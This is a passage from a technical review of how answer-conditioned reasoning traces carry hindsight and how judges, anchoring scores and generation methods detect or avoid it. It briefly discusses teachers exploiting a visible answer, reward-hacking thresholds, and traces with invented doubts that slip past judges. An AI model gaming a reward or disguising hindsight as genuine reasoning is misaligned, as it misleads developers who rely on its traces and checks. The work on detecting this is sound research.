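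avg log p_S(A | Q, R) + α min log p_S(A | Q, R) − λ(avg Dₜ + α max Dₜ).

Here p_S(A | Q, R) denotes the probabilities the student assigns to the solution's tokens given the question and the explanation, and avg and min are taken over those tokens. Dₜ is the KL divergence at token t of the explanation between the teacher's predictions with the solution visible and the student's predictions from the question and the earlier tokens. The constants α and λ set how much each part counts.

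The first part alone would reward hindsight, because the teacher could make the solution easy to predict by repeating it. The penalty on Dₜ prevents this by lowering the teacher's reward for tokens that only someone with the solution would expect. At "consider x =" in the quadratic, the teacher gives 12 a probability of 1, while the student might give it 1/8. The divergence is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which barely changes the average over a long trace but sets the maximum at 3, so the penalty still catches an isolated leap.

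The penalty does not distinguish a leap from a step that is new to the student. If the student hasn't been trained on factor searches, it may assign the first step of a genuine search as low a probability as an unexplained 12. Over many tokens and examples, the penalty could push a teacher towards methods the student has already learned.

Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher in this way, then trained students on its explanations. They compared these students with others trained on much larger reasoning models' traces, which earlier developers had filtered and tidied. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on about 17,000 of the new teacher's examples scored 23.3% on AIME 2024, 82.8% on MATH-500 and 42.4% on GPQA-Diamond. A student trained on Bespoke's processed traces for the same questions scored 20.0%, 82.0% and 37.8%. The AIME difference is a single problem, but the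 new teacher's students did better in all twelve comparisons across two student sizes and two dataset sizes.

Traces written with the solution in view can therefore make good training data if training discourages the teacher from exploiting the solution. The comparison tests the whole method, though, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the divergence penalty. Cetin and colleagues also used the reward to train a teacher, not to filter existing traces. A developer could compute the same quantities for an existing dataset, but would need to test whether discarding high-divergence traces improves a student.

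### When a likely answer is a good sign

Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also scored traces by how likely they make the correct answer. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in, and it need not work from left to right. A developer can reserve some blanks for the answer and read off the model's probabilities for them while the reasoning is still incomplete. Given a reference answer a*, the score of a partial trace is

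Σⱼ log p(aⱼ = a*ⱼ | Q, the reasoning so far),

where j runs over the tokens of the answer. The researchers had LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, solve the GSM8K test problems from left to right, and compared the scores of its unfinished solutions with whether they ended correctly. Partway through, the scores predicted success better than those of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps. The same calculation with two ordinary language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, was much less informative until late in the solution.

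This makes the score promising for stopping failing attempts early, but a poor test for hindsight. It predicts whether the final answer will be right, which a correctness filter can check at the end. It would also be higher for "consider x = 12" than for the first lines of a factor search, because 12 becomes likely as soon as it appears. Horvitz and colleagues tested the score on solutions that the model wrote without the answer. In those solutions, a likely answer suggests that the attempt will succeed, while in an answer-conditioned trace it may mean only that the teacher has revealed the answer.

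Peng and colleagues found that, by a tenth of the way through, traces from the skeleton method had raised the log-probability of the answer by 0.035, about twice as much as neutral traces (0.018). By the end, they had raised it by 0.111, less than the 0.141 for neutral traces. The skeleton method therefore looks worse on a test of how early the answer becomes available, but better on a test of the whole trace.

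Horvitz and colleagues also used the diffusion model to write answer-conditioned traces, putting the correct answer in the reserved blanks before the model filled in the reasoning. They did this for 1,419 training problems that LLaDA-8B-Instruct had failed. A filter that checks the final answer would have kept all the traces, but GPT-4o judged only 43% of them correct, and the specialised grader accepted 38%.

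Even so, training on such traces helped a weak model. The base version of LLaDA-8B wrote them for the whole GSM8K training set, and fine-tuning on them raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 66.1%, slightly above the 64.6% it reached with human-written solutions. GPT-J showed a similar gain in the *STaR* experiments.

### Where these tests mislead

Easy problems distort TRACE and trajectory anchoring in opposite directions. A strong model can solve the quadratic without reading any reasoning, so its forced answer will be right wherever the trace is cut, and TRACE will give an honest factor search the highest possible score. Trajectory anchoring will tend to miss hindsight. If the scoring model already assigns 12 a high probability, showing it the answer barely reduces its uncertainty, and even "consider x = 12" will look independent of the answer.

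Testing the model with no reasoning shows how much of the early success comes from the question. In the tutoring study, the small model answered 11.6% of the problems correctly this way. A developer can subtract that baseline or leave out the problems that the model solves immediately. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a model can guess from multiple-choice options or keeps reasoning long after it has found the answer.

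Another useful check is whether a cut trace already contains the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses "gold-in-trace rate" for the share of cut traces that do. When forced answers are often right, a low rate means the model is working out the answer without having written it, while a high rate means it may be copying. For filtering, an answer already written in the cut trace is the more worrying case, because the student will learn to write it there.

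The choice of threshold also matters. Wang and colleagues classed a response as hacking if its score exceeded the model's average before reinforcement learning. That works only if the original model did not already exploit the answer. A teacher that follows instructions may exploit it from the start, which would raise the threshold so that traces that should be flagged fall below it. A sample of traces generated without the answer, on problems of similar difficulty, would give a safer baseline.

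Compute and model access also limit these tests. Anchoring measures need next-token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide in full. A developer can score a closed teacher's traces with an open model, but the result then describes how the answer would affect the open model's predictions rather than the teacher's. TRACE needs only answers, but it needs many, and the model must accept a partly written trace. Five answers at each of five cuts would require about 10.9 million forced answers for a dataset of 435,000 traces, the size of the gpt-oss-120b collection described earlier. Each answer is short, and a developer could generate fewer by testing a sample and using the results to decide whether to accept the whole batch.

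The position of the answer can also distort corruption tests, which alter a trace instead of cutting it. A corruption test changes one step, gives the altered trace back to a model, and checks whether the model's answer changes. A changed answer is taken as a sign that the step mattered. But many mathematics traces end with a line such as "the answer is 12", and the model can copy that line and ignore everything above it. Changing the factor pair from 7 and 12 to 6 and 14 would then have no effect, while changing the last line would have a large one. This would make it look as if all the important reasoning happened at the end, even though the last line only states the answer.

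Deleting the final answer line before the test removes the most obvious source of this error. The developer should also check how often the model answers correctly from the question alone, and corrupt steps throughout the trace. Even then, the test measures only what a model relies on when it reads a finished trace. The teacher that wrote the trace may have relied on something else, such as an answer in its prompt.

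## How much hindsight remains after filtering?

A developer can use a judge's verdict or an anchoring score to discard traces, but the student trains on the traces that remain. How many of those are bad depends on the share p of traces that were bad before filtering, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Of all the traces, a fraction p(1 − d) are bad and pass the filter, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) are good and pass. The bad share of the kept traces is therefore

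p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If a judge rejects 90% of bad traces (d) and 10% of good ones (f), the result depends on how many traces were bad to begin with. If 500 of 1,000 traces are bad, the filter keeps 50 of them along with 450 good ones, so the bad share falls from 50% to 10%. If 900 are bad, it keeps 90 bad traces and 90 good ones, so the bad share falls only from 90% to 50%. If all 1,000 are bad, it keeps 100, all of them bad.

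The formula is easier to use with odds. Filtering multiplies the ratio of bad traces to good ones by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 1/9 for this judge whatever the starting ratio. A developer can therefore work backward from a target. To bring the bad share down to 5% with f at 10%, the judge must catch 95.3% of the bad traces if half of all traces are bad before filtering, and 99.5% if nine-tenths are.

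A filter that leaves a low share of bad steps can still discard many sound ones. At the single-step rates that Mittal and Arike measured, with half the steps altered, 7.0% of the steps kept by DeepSeek-V3.1 would be bad, compared with 8.2% for o4-mini. But DeepSeek-V3.1 would keep only 352 of every 500 sound steps, while o4-mini would keep 448.

"Bad" also has to mean the same thing in p, d and f. The calculations below count a trace as bad if the teacher had the answer in its prompt, so they don't measure how much damage the traces would do.

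### Using an early answer as the flag

Lee and colleagues measured how often each kind of trace states its answer early, and those rates can serve as d and f for a program that discards such traces. Given 1,000 traces, half of each kind, a program that looks for the answer in the first 20% of the reasoning would discard 237 answer-conditioned traces and 133 answer-blind ones. Of the 630 left, 263 (about 42%) would be answer-conditioned. The table repeats this calculation for other rules. The two rates in each row come from Lee and colleagues, but the last two columns are calculated from those rates and are not results they report.

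| Discard a trace if it contains | Answer-conditioned traces flagged (%) | Answer-blind traces flagged (%) | Kept from 1,000 | Answer-conditioned share of kept traces (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics: the answer in the first 5% | 41.9 | 13.3 | 724 | 40.1 |
| Mathematics: the answer in the first 20% | 47.4 | 26.6 | 630 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics: the answer in the first 1,000 characters | 42.0 | 12.2 | 729 | 39.8 |
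| Mathematics: the answer in the first 8,000 characters | 59.0 | 38.3 | 514 | 39.9 |
| Code: a piece of the reference program in the first 20% | 13.0 | 1.3 | 929 | 46.9 |
| Code: a piece of the reference program anywhere | 92.1 | 12.2 | 479 | 8.3 |

In mathematics, about 40% of the traces that remain after filtering are answer-conditioned, whether the filter searches 1,000 characters or 8,000. The longer search catches more answer-conditioned traces, but it also discards many more answer-blind ones. Since making the rule stricter hardly changes the proportion, a developer who wants a purer dataset needs a different kind of evidence.

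In code, by contrast, a plain text search for passages from the reference program works well, because the teacher nearly always copied some of it word for word and answer-blind traces rarely matched it. A developer who has the reference program can run this search without a judge, but it would probably catch much less if the prompt told the teacher not to copy.

### What else the filter changes

Filtering also changes the mix of problems. Among the problems whose answer-conditioned traces stated the answer early, 48.9% of the answer-blind traces did so too, compared with 6.0% in the other group. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups partly differ in difficulty. Applying the 20% rule to the answer-blind traces alone would discard about 214 of the 438 in the early group and 30 of the 497 in the other. The early group would shrink from 47% of the data to 32%, even though none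 of the traces were answer-conditioned.

Some of these are probably easy problems that a solver finishes quickly. Others may have a small number as their answer, which turns up in the working by chance. Losing them may do little harm, since students trained on answer-blind traces from either group scored about the same. But if a student improves after filtering, the developer can't tell whether less hindsight or harder problems caused the improvement.

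Filtering also changes which kind of hindsight remains. Suppose that 80% of a teacher's answer-conditioned traces for the quadratic open with "consider x = 12", and the other 20% add invented doubts. If a judge rejects 95% of the plain traces but only 20% of those with doubts, its overall detection rate is 80%. Of every 1,000 such traces, it passes 40 plain ones and 160 with doubts. Traces with invented doubts, which the judge usually misses, now make up 80% of the hindsight in the student's training data instead of 20%.

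Asking the same judge again does not solve this, because repetition averages out the random variation in its verdicts but not its bias toward traces with doubts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a mathematical study of sampling with imperfect judges, gives each candidate its own fixed probability of acceptance, so repeated verdicts on one candidate are not independent. In the example, a majority vote over three readings would pass the traces with doubts 90% of the time instead of 80%, and the plain ones less than 1% of the time. About 97% of the remaining hindsight traces would then contain invented doubts.

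### Sampling until a trace passes

Many developers want at least one trace for every problem, so they keep sampling until one passes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, show that the chance that the final solution is correct then approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Here, that is one minus the bad share given by the formula. In their tests of 144 solver-judge pairings, with up to ten attempts per problem, precision predicted the actual improvement better as the number of attempts grew.

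Precision also depends on difficulty, however, and resampling gives hard problems more weight than a single pass would. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with two groups of tasks, easy and hard. Suppose there are 1,000 problems of each type, 10% of traces on the easy problems and 90% on the hard ones are bad, and d and f are again 90% and 10%. With one trace per problem, the filter keeps 820 easy traces, 10 of them bad, and 180 hard traces, 90 of them bad, so 10% of the kept traces are bad overall. If the developer instead resamples until every problem has a kept trace, the hard problems supply 1,000 traces, half of them bad, and the overall share rises to about 26%. The judge's error rates are unchanged, but hard problems, where its verdicts are less reliable, now supply half of the kept traces instead of 18%.

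In practice, the share of bad traces among those with correct answers seems to grow with difficulty. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics using traces that a program can check. It found that 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems had invalid traces, while on problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together.

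Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one. People and two language models then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions. The table gives the percentage that each considered wrong.

| Checked by | Accepted within 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
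| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

Even if every objection from the DeepSeek model was right, discarding the solutions it faulted in the last column would leave 24.6 wrong solutions among 75.6, or about a third. Both judges are old models, and the faults were not specifically hindsight rationalisation. But the pattern matches the formula's prediction, and a developer using either judge's verdicts would have estimated the share of bad solutions at only about a quarter to a half of the human figure.

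### When two judges miss the same traces

Suppose a developer adds a second judge with the same error rates and discards a trace if either one objects. If their errors were independent, both would miss a bad trace 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their errors have correlation φ, the probability is

(1 − d)² + φd(1 − d).

With φ = 0.39, the chance that both judges err on the same trace is 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. If half the traces in a dataset are bad, filtering with one judge leaves a dataset that is 10% bad. Adding a second judge would reduce that to 1.2% if their errors were independent, but only to 5.1% with this correlation. The second judge therefore roughly halves the share of bad traces instead of nearly eliminating it.

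The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes,

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/φ, about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

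Ambiguity in some of the pairs can't explain much of the result. The judges may have shared a defensible reading that most people rejected, but the effective number rose only to 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason first increased the correlation to 0.46. The correlation comes from classifying sentences and combines every kind of error, so applying it to missed hindsight is only illustrative.

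Mittal and Arike's results allow a similar check on reasoning steps. Of 450 altered steps, o4-mini missed 36 and DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 24. Their published counts imply that both models missed nine of the same steps, compared with about two if their misses were independent. The two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, shared at least 23 misses, compared with about six if independent. Flagging a step when either o4-mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 flags it would reduce o4-mini's 36 misses to nine, but would also add DeepSeek-V3.1's many false positives.

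Two judges from different companies are not always safer than two from the same company. In Kohli's study, pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, barely above the 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer needs to measure how often judges miss the same cases, using labelled traces. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for false factual claims, and checks the accepted claims most at risk of a shared miss against evidence. For hindsight, the closest equivalent to that check would be to consult the log of prompts.

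### Estimating hindsight from imperfect verdicts

A developer who obtains traces from someone else may not have that log, and so may not know p. The share of traces that a judge flags is a biased estimate of it. If c is the flagged share, then c = pd + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

p = (c − f) / (d − f).

If a judge with d = 90% and f = 10% flags 18% of the traces in a dataset, an estimated 0.08/0.8 = 10% of them are bad overall. The formula for filtering then predicts that 1.2% of the kept traces will be bad. Rerunning the same judge on the kept traces cannot check this prediction, because the judge has already passed all of them.

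This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in d and f, which a developer must estimate from a labelled calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's behaviour in large samples.

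The correction works poorly with a weak judge, because dividing by a small d − f magnifies every error. With 100 labelled traces of each kind, a very large dataset and a true share of 50%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for the judge above. For the rule that searches the first 20% of a trace, where d − f is 0.208, it would be about 31 points, which is too wide to be useful.

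The values of d and f may also change with the teacher. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The equivalent of d − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models in a biology comparison, the corrected estimate favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

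The early-answer rule has the same weakness. Its d − f is the change in the answer-first rate, which ranged from 26.6 to −0.2 points across Lee and colleagues' eight models. A calibration from Qwen3-4B would therefore be useless for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

A change in the share of bad traces matters less. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with a method that learns to convert a judge's scores directly into human labels. The learned method used labels more efficiently, but its estimates were off by 14 percentage points when 30% or 70% of the calibration examples were good and the true figure was about 51%. The average error of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 points. A developer can therefore calibrate on equal numbers of good and bad traces even if the real dataset contains few bad ones, as long as the traces are otherwise similar.

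### Testing a filter before using it

The following design would measure d and f for a particular teacher and judge, then test whether the filter helps a student.

1. Have one teacher write matched pairs of answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces that reach the correct answer, as Lee and colleagues did, and label them from the log of prompts. The answer-conditioned prompts should match those the developer plans to use, because a request to hide the answer could lower d.

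2. Make a second copy of the traces and delete every explicit mention of the answer before the conclusion. Edit both kinds of trace in the same way, so that the judge cannot use the gaps as a cue. If the detection rate collapses, the judge was mainly finding early answers, which a text search can do more cheaply.

3. Record the judge's score for every trace, and calculate d and f at every possible threshold. Do this separately for each level of difficulty, measured by how often the teacher succeeds without the answer. Estimating a detection rate near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 answer-conditioned traces per level, and one near 50% takes about 380.

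4. Repeat the test with a judge from a different family than the teacher. Across 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that judges improved results most when grading solutions from other families and least when grading their own. They tested judgments of correctness, so the advantage may not extend to hindsight. Count the traces that both judges miss.

5. Have people read a sample of kept and discarded traces without knowing which prompt produced them or what the judge decided. They should assess whether a solver without the answer could have found each step, since the log already shows whether the teacher had the answer. This would reveal whether the filter is discarding answer-blind traces that are good examples, or answer-conditioned ones that are harmless.

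6. Train one student on the traces that the judge selects and another on traces drawn at random from the same unfiltered pool. Match the two sets in number, length and difficulty, and repeat the training with several random seeds. The test needs to be large, because Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for their 16.2-point penalty ran from 12.2 to 19.2 points on 500 problems, so a similar test could easily miss a gain of two or three points.

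Lee and colleagues removed the early-answer traces from their answer-conditioned set, which left 497 of 935. In all three runs, students trained on the remaining traces scored 5.0 to 7.0 points higher on MATH-500 than students trained on the full set. Every trace in both sets was written from a known answer, so the gain did not come from lowering the share of such traces. Some of it may have come from the filtered set being about half the size, since a student that takes fewer training steps on harmful text may be harmed less. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because students trained on the 438 discarded traces did much worse, scoring 64.2% to 71.8%. Training a student on 497 randomly chosen traces would show how much of the gain came from the selection.

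## Is it better to filter traces or to generate them differently?

A judge filter that beats random selection may still be a poor use of computation, because a developer could use the same computation to have the teacher write better traces. The main options for doing so differ in how much of the answer the teacher sees while writing.

| Method | What the teacher sees | Where the extra cost falls |
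|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind generation with a correctness filter | The question | Repeated attempts on hard problems |
| Answer-blind generation, with a judge picking the best attempt | The question | Several attempts and a judgment for every question |
| Answer-conditioned generation with a judge filter | The question and the answer | A judgment for every trace, and replacements for rejected ones |
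| Skeleton-guided generation | The question, the answer and an abstract plan | Writing the plan, and often training a teacher to write good ones |
| Partial hints | The question and a hint drawn from the answer | Failed attempts, and a second model to write the hints |

### What filtering adds to answer-blind traces

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, and found that no method of verifying or filtering answers gave a significant improvement. In the mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answer-blind traces. The researchers applied each filter to them, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the traces that passed. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a version of the same paper submitted to a 2026 conference, gives these scores:

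| Filter | Average of eight tests | Average of the three mathematics tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (all 63,200 traces) | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Remove answers not in English | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 |

Filtering traces with a model verifier did worse than keeping a random half of them. The gap on the mathematics tests is 3.4 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so it is probably real, although one bad result is less surprising when many filters were tested. The verifier likely did worse because it rejected more traces on hard problems and left the student with easier ones. The researchers had chosen mathematics questions that draw long responses because this raised scores, and a verifier that removed the hardest questions would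 undo part of that gain.

Some filters did better in code and science than in mathematics, but training on every trace worked about as well, so Guha and colleagues dropped the filtering step. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a similar result for questions about images. Filtering by length or by difficulty lowered scores, apparently because the remaining answers were less varied, and the developers kept all 583,000 traces.

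These results don't test a hindsight judge, because DeepSeek-R1 worked without the answers, so its traces should have contained little hindsight, and the verifier was looking for incorrect answers. But they show that filtering has a downside even when the filter's verdicts are reasonable, because its benefit has to make up for the lost volume and variety.

A judge can partly avoid that problem by choosing among several attempts at each question, so that every question keeps at least one trace. Peng and colleagues tested this on 16,000 user requests. Qwen3-Max-Preview wrote three answer-blind responses to each request and picked the best. A student trained on its choices scored 46.7 on ArenaHard, against 45.2 for a student trained on single responses. With Kimi2.5 as the teacher, the scores were 39.2 and 37.8. Generating three times as many responses therefore raised scores by about 1.5 points.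 The comparison did not include a student trained on all three responses. Such a student might have scored higher still, since Guha and colleagues found large gains from keeping up to 16 answers per question.

In the same comparison, students trained on plain answer-conditioned traces scored 44.0 with Qwen3-Max-Preview as the teacher and 35.4 with Kimi2.5. Both scores are lower than those from single answer-blind responses, so seeing a polished reply did not help a strong teacher that could already write a good one.

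### When the teacher rarely succeeds

Answer-blind generation with a correctness filter removes the supplied answer as a source of hindsight, and Lee and colleagues' student kept its accuracy after training on such traces. The drawback is the cost of hard problems. If a teacher solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, it needs 1/s attempts on average, and its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

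1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A success takes two attempts on average at s = 50%, and 100 at s = 1%. At 1%, a developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success should allow for 299 attempts. The unaided attempts at hard problems in Kim and colleagues' study averaged about 13,000 tokens, so one correct trace at a 1% success rate would take about 1.3 million tokens on average. If the teacher can't solve the problem at all, more attempts won't produce a correct trace.

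Repeated sampling also collects lucky guesses. Suppose a teacher derives the answer to a five-option question in 1% of its attempts and otherwise picks an option at random. It will guess correctly in 19.8% of attempts, and only about one accepted trace in 21 will contain a real derivation. The bad traces contain poor reasoning, but the teacher wrote them without being given the answer, so a judge that checks steps would be more useful than one that looks for signs of a known answer.

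*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used answer-blind sampling where the known answer was a person's opinion. The data included human ratings of short stories, such as a score from 1 to 5 for complexity, with no record of the raters' reasons. A reasoning model read each story and the rating instructions, but not the human rating, and wrote several traces, each ending in a rating. The researchers used the first trace whose rating matched the person's. Fine-tuning open models on these traces brought their ratings closer to human ones, as did using the traces to write clearer instructions for closed models.

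Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a matching rating makes a trace more likely to resemble the person's thinking but doesn't guarantee it. On a five-point scale, a model that rated at random would have an 83% chance of matching the human's rating at least once in eight attempts. Even so, a matching trace supports a rating that the model that wrote it reached without being told, as the student will have to.

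The method only works when answers are short enough to match exactly. A teacher will never reproduce a 500-word reply by chance. For open-ended questions, the developer has to either replace exact matching with a judge that decides whether two replies are close enough, or show the teacher the reply.

### Does the answer improve the reasoning?

Showing a teacher the answer makes it easier to obtain a trace that reaches that answer, but there is less reason to think it improves the reasoning steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash, write traces for four sets of questions with and without the correct answer in the prompt. They then used an automatic method to score the traces for qualities such as faithfulness and informativeness.

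Giving the models the answer improved the traces of all four only on eSNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Faithfulness on that dataset rose by 0.02 to 0.06, from about 0.7. The answer is an unusually useful hint there because it states the relationship that the trace has to explain. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1's traces were slightly but significantly worse when it was given the answer.

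Seeing the answer also brought no consistent benefit when the same models checked existing solutions for faulty steps. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on a set of logically invalid steps fell from 69% to 62% when it saw the answer. A judge that looks for ordinary errors may therefore gain little from a reference answer, although the test did not cover hindsight rationalisation.

Ling and colleagues didn't train students on the traces, and a modern model gains little from seeing the answers to grade-school problems. Their result applies to cases where the teacher could have solved the problem alone. When it can't, giving it the answer makes it possible to get a trace at all.

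Their proposed alternative, CRAFT, uses agreement between traces instead of an answer or a judge. A model writes several traces for one question, and a program removes steps whose vocabulary differs sharply from what the traces have in common. The program arranges the remaining steps in a graph and drops any link that too few traces share. The model then writes a new trace by following the graph in order. The researchers report an average gain of more than 10% in final-answer accuracy. Relying on agreement could be a mistake for training data, though, because two solvers who both reach 12 may try different wrong values on the way. A consensus rule would tend to delete these failed attempts and keep the direct route, leaving a trace as tidy as one written from a known answer.

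### Writing a plan first

In Peng and colleagues' skeleton method, the teacher can see the answer but writes its trace from an abstract plan. The plan, or skeleton, has the form

S = ⟨(f₁, c₁), …, (fₙ, cₙ)⟩,

where each fᵢ is one of eight tags (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtrack, reflection and branch) and each cᵢ describes the purpose of a step without giving its result. The teacher samples S from P(S|Q,A) and then the full trace R from P(R|S,Q,A).

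A good skeleton for the quadratic might read:

1. Planning: turn the equation into a condition on two whole numbers.
2. Branch: list the pairs that could satisfy it.
3. Evaluation: test each pair against the condition.
4. Inference: read off the positive root.

A teacher that follows this plan has to write out the factor search. If the third step were instead "check that 12 satisfies the equation", the skeleton would contain the answer, and the teacher would probably produce the hindsight trace again. Peng and colleagues designed the distilled version of the method partly to prevent such leaks.

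The teacher has the answer in both phases, so even with a good skeleton it can write out five failing pairs when the answer already shows that the sixth will work.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote traces for 100,000 user requests with reference replies from Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard after training on neutral traces, 56.3 with skeleton traces and 59.5 with traces from the distilled skeleton method. Across four student models and four tests, the skeleton method beat the neutral prompt and the distilled version beat both in all 16 comparisons.

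The method also did better than selecting from answer-blind responses. In the comparison on 16,000 requests, the score was 48.2 with skeleton traces, 46.7 with the best of three responses, and 55.1 with the distilled method. With Kimi2.5, the scores were 39.6, 39.2 and 44.0, in the same order. The plain skeleton method's lead is small, and the distilled method's larger lead required a specially trained teacher. The teacher model in each setting was also the evaluator, but any bias towards its own students would apply to all of them, so it can't easily explain the differences.

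The results on difficult science and mathematics are much less encouraging.

| Training traces | Qwen3-8B: GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B: AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B: GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B: AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 58.1 | 70.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| Neutral | 49.5 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| Suppression | 51.0 | 35.0 | 60.1 | 52.5 |
| Skeleton | 53.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| Distilled skeleton | 56.6 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 59.2 |

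Training on neutral traces cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score by more than half. The distilled skeleton method recovered only about 30% of the loss for Qwen3-8B and about 15% for Qwen3-32B. A developer who cares about mathematics would do better to leave either model as it is than to train it on any of these datasets.

Peng and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the training questions, which included little competition-level mathematics, and partly to traces that taught the students to reason confidently and without exploring. The table can't separate these causes because it includes no student trained on answer-blind traces for the same questions. If such a student also fell to around 45, the distilled method would have removed most of the harm from hindsight, but if it stayed near 70, most of the harm would remain. The choice of questions can't explain the gap of about 11 points between the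 neutral and distilled students, though that gap is only about three of the 30 problems in AIME 2025.

### Giving hints instead of answers

The teacher can also get just enough help to continue by itself. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, never sees the reference solution. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads it and acts as a tutor. When the teacher's attempt fails, the tutor finds the last paragraph that made progress, deletes everything after it, and inserts a hint there. The hints have five levels. For the quadratic, they might run as follows:

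| Level | What the hint contains | Possible hint |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | "I should factor the left side." |
| 1 | The specific claim to establish | "I need two whole-number roots with product −84 and sum 5." |
| 2 | A method for that claim | "I can list the factor pairs of 84 and look for a difference of 5." |
| 3 | An outline of the whole argument | "I'll find the pair, write the factors and take the positive root." |
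| 4 | The single step that the teacher is stuck on | "7 and 12 differ by 5, so the roots are 12 and −7." |

The tutor rewrote each hint in the teacher's style, but the teacher still often ignored it. The researchers therefore blocked words such as "wait" and "actually", along with the marker that ends the reasoning, for 200 tokens after each hint. A judge would be unlikely to tell which paragraph came from the tutor, but the generation record identifies it exactly.

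The teacher solved 768 of 2,500 competition problems without help in one attempt, and with hints it produced accepted traces for another 1,362. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on five versions of the data. Each resulting student model made 1,440 attempts, and graders scored each proof out of 7.

| Training traces | Number | AIME 2024–2026 (%) | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
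|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted traces, with and without hints | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 |
| Accepted traces without failed generations | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |
| The same, also without heavily hinted traces | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 |

Filtering helped here. One filter removed 121 failed generations, mostly traces that a program had shortened badly or whose reasoning had spilled into the final solution. This raised the AIME score and the number of nearly complete proofs, though the mean proof score fell slightly. The other filter removed 219 heavily hinted traces, in which the tutor had given its strongest hints without any progress. This hardly changed the scores, but the student then finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts without intervention, up from 820, and fewer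 of the others ended in repetition.

Both filters relied mainly on records from generation, which took no extra work to consult. The researchers also predicted what each filter would change before testing the students. But the evidence is still thin. The AIME gain over training on all unaided attempts was 1.0 point before the first filter (95% interval −2.4 to 4.3) and 3.9 points after it (1.0 to 6.9), but these intervals overlap. The 41 good proofs came from only six problems. None of the five datasets was a control with the same number of traces removed at random.

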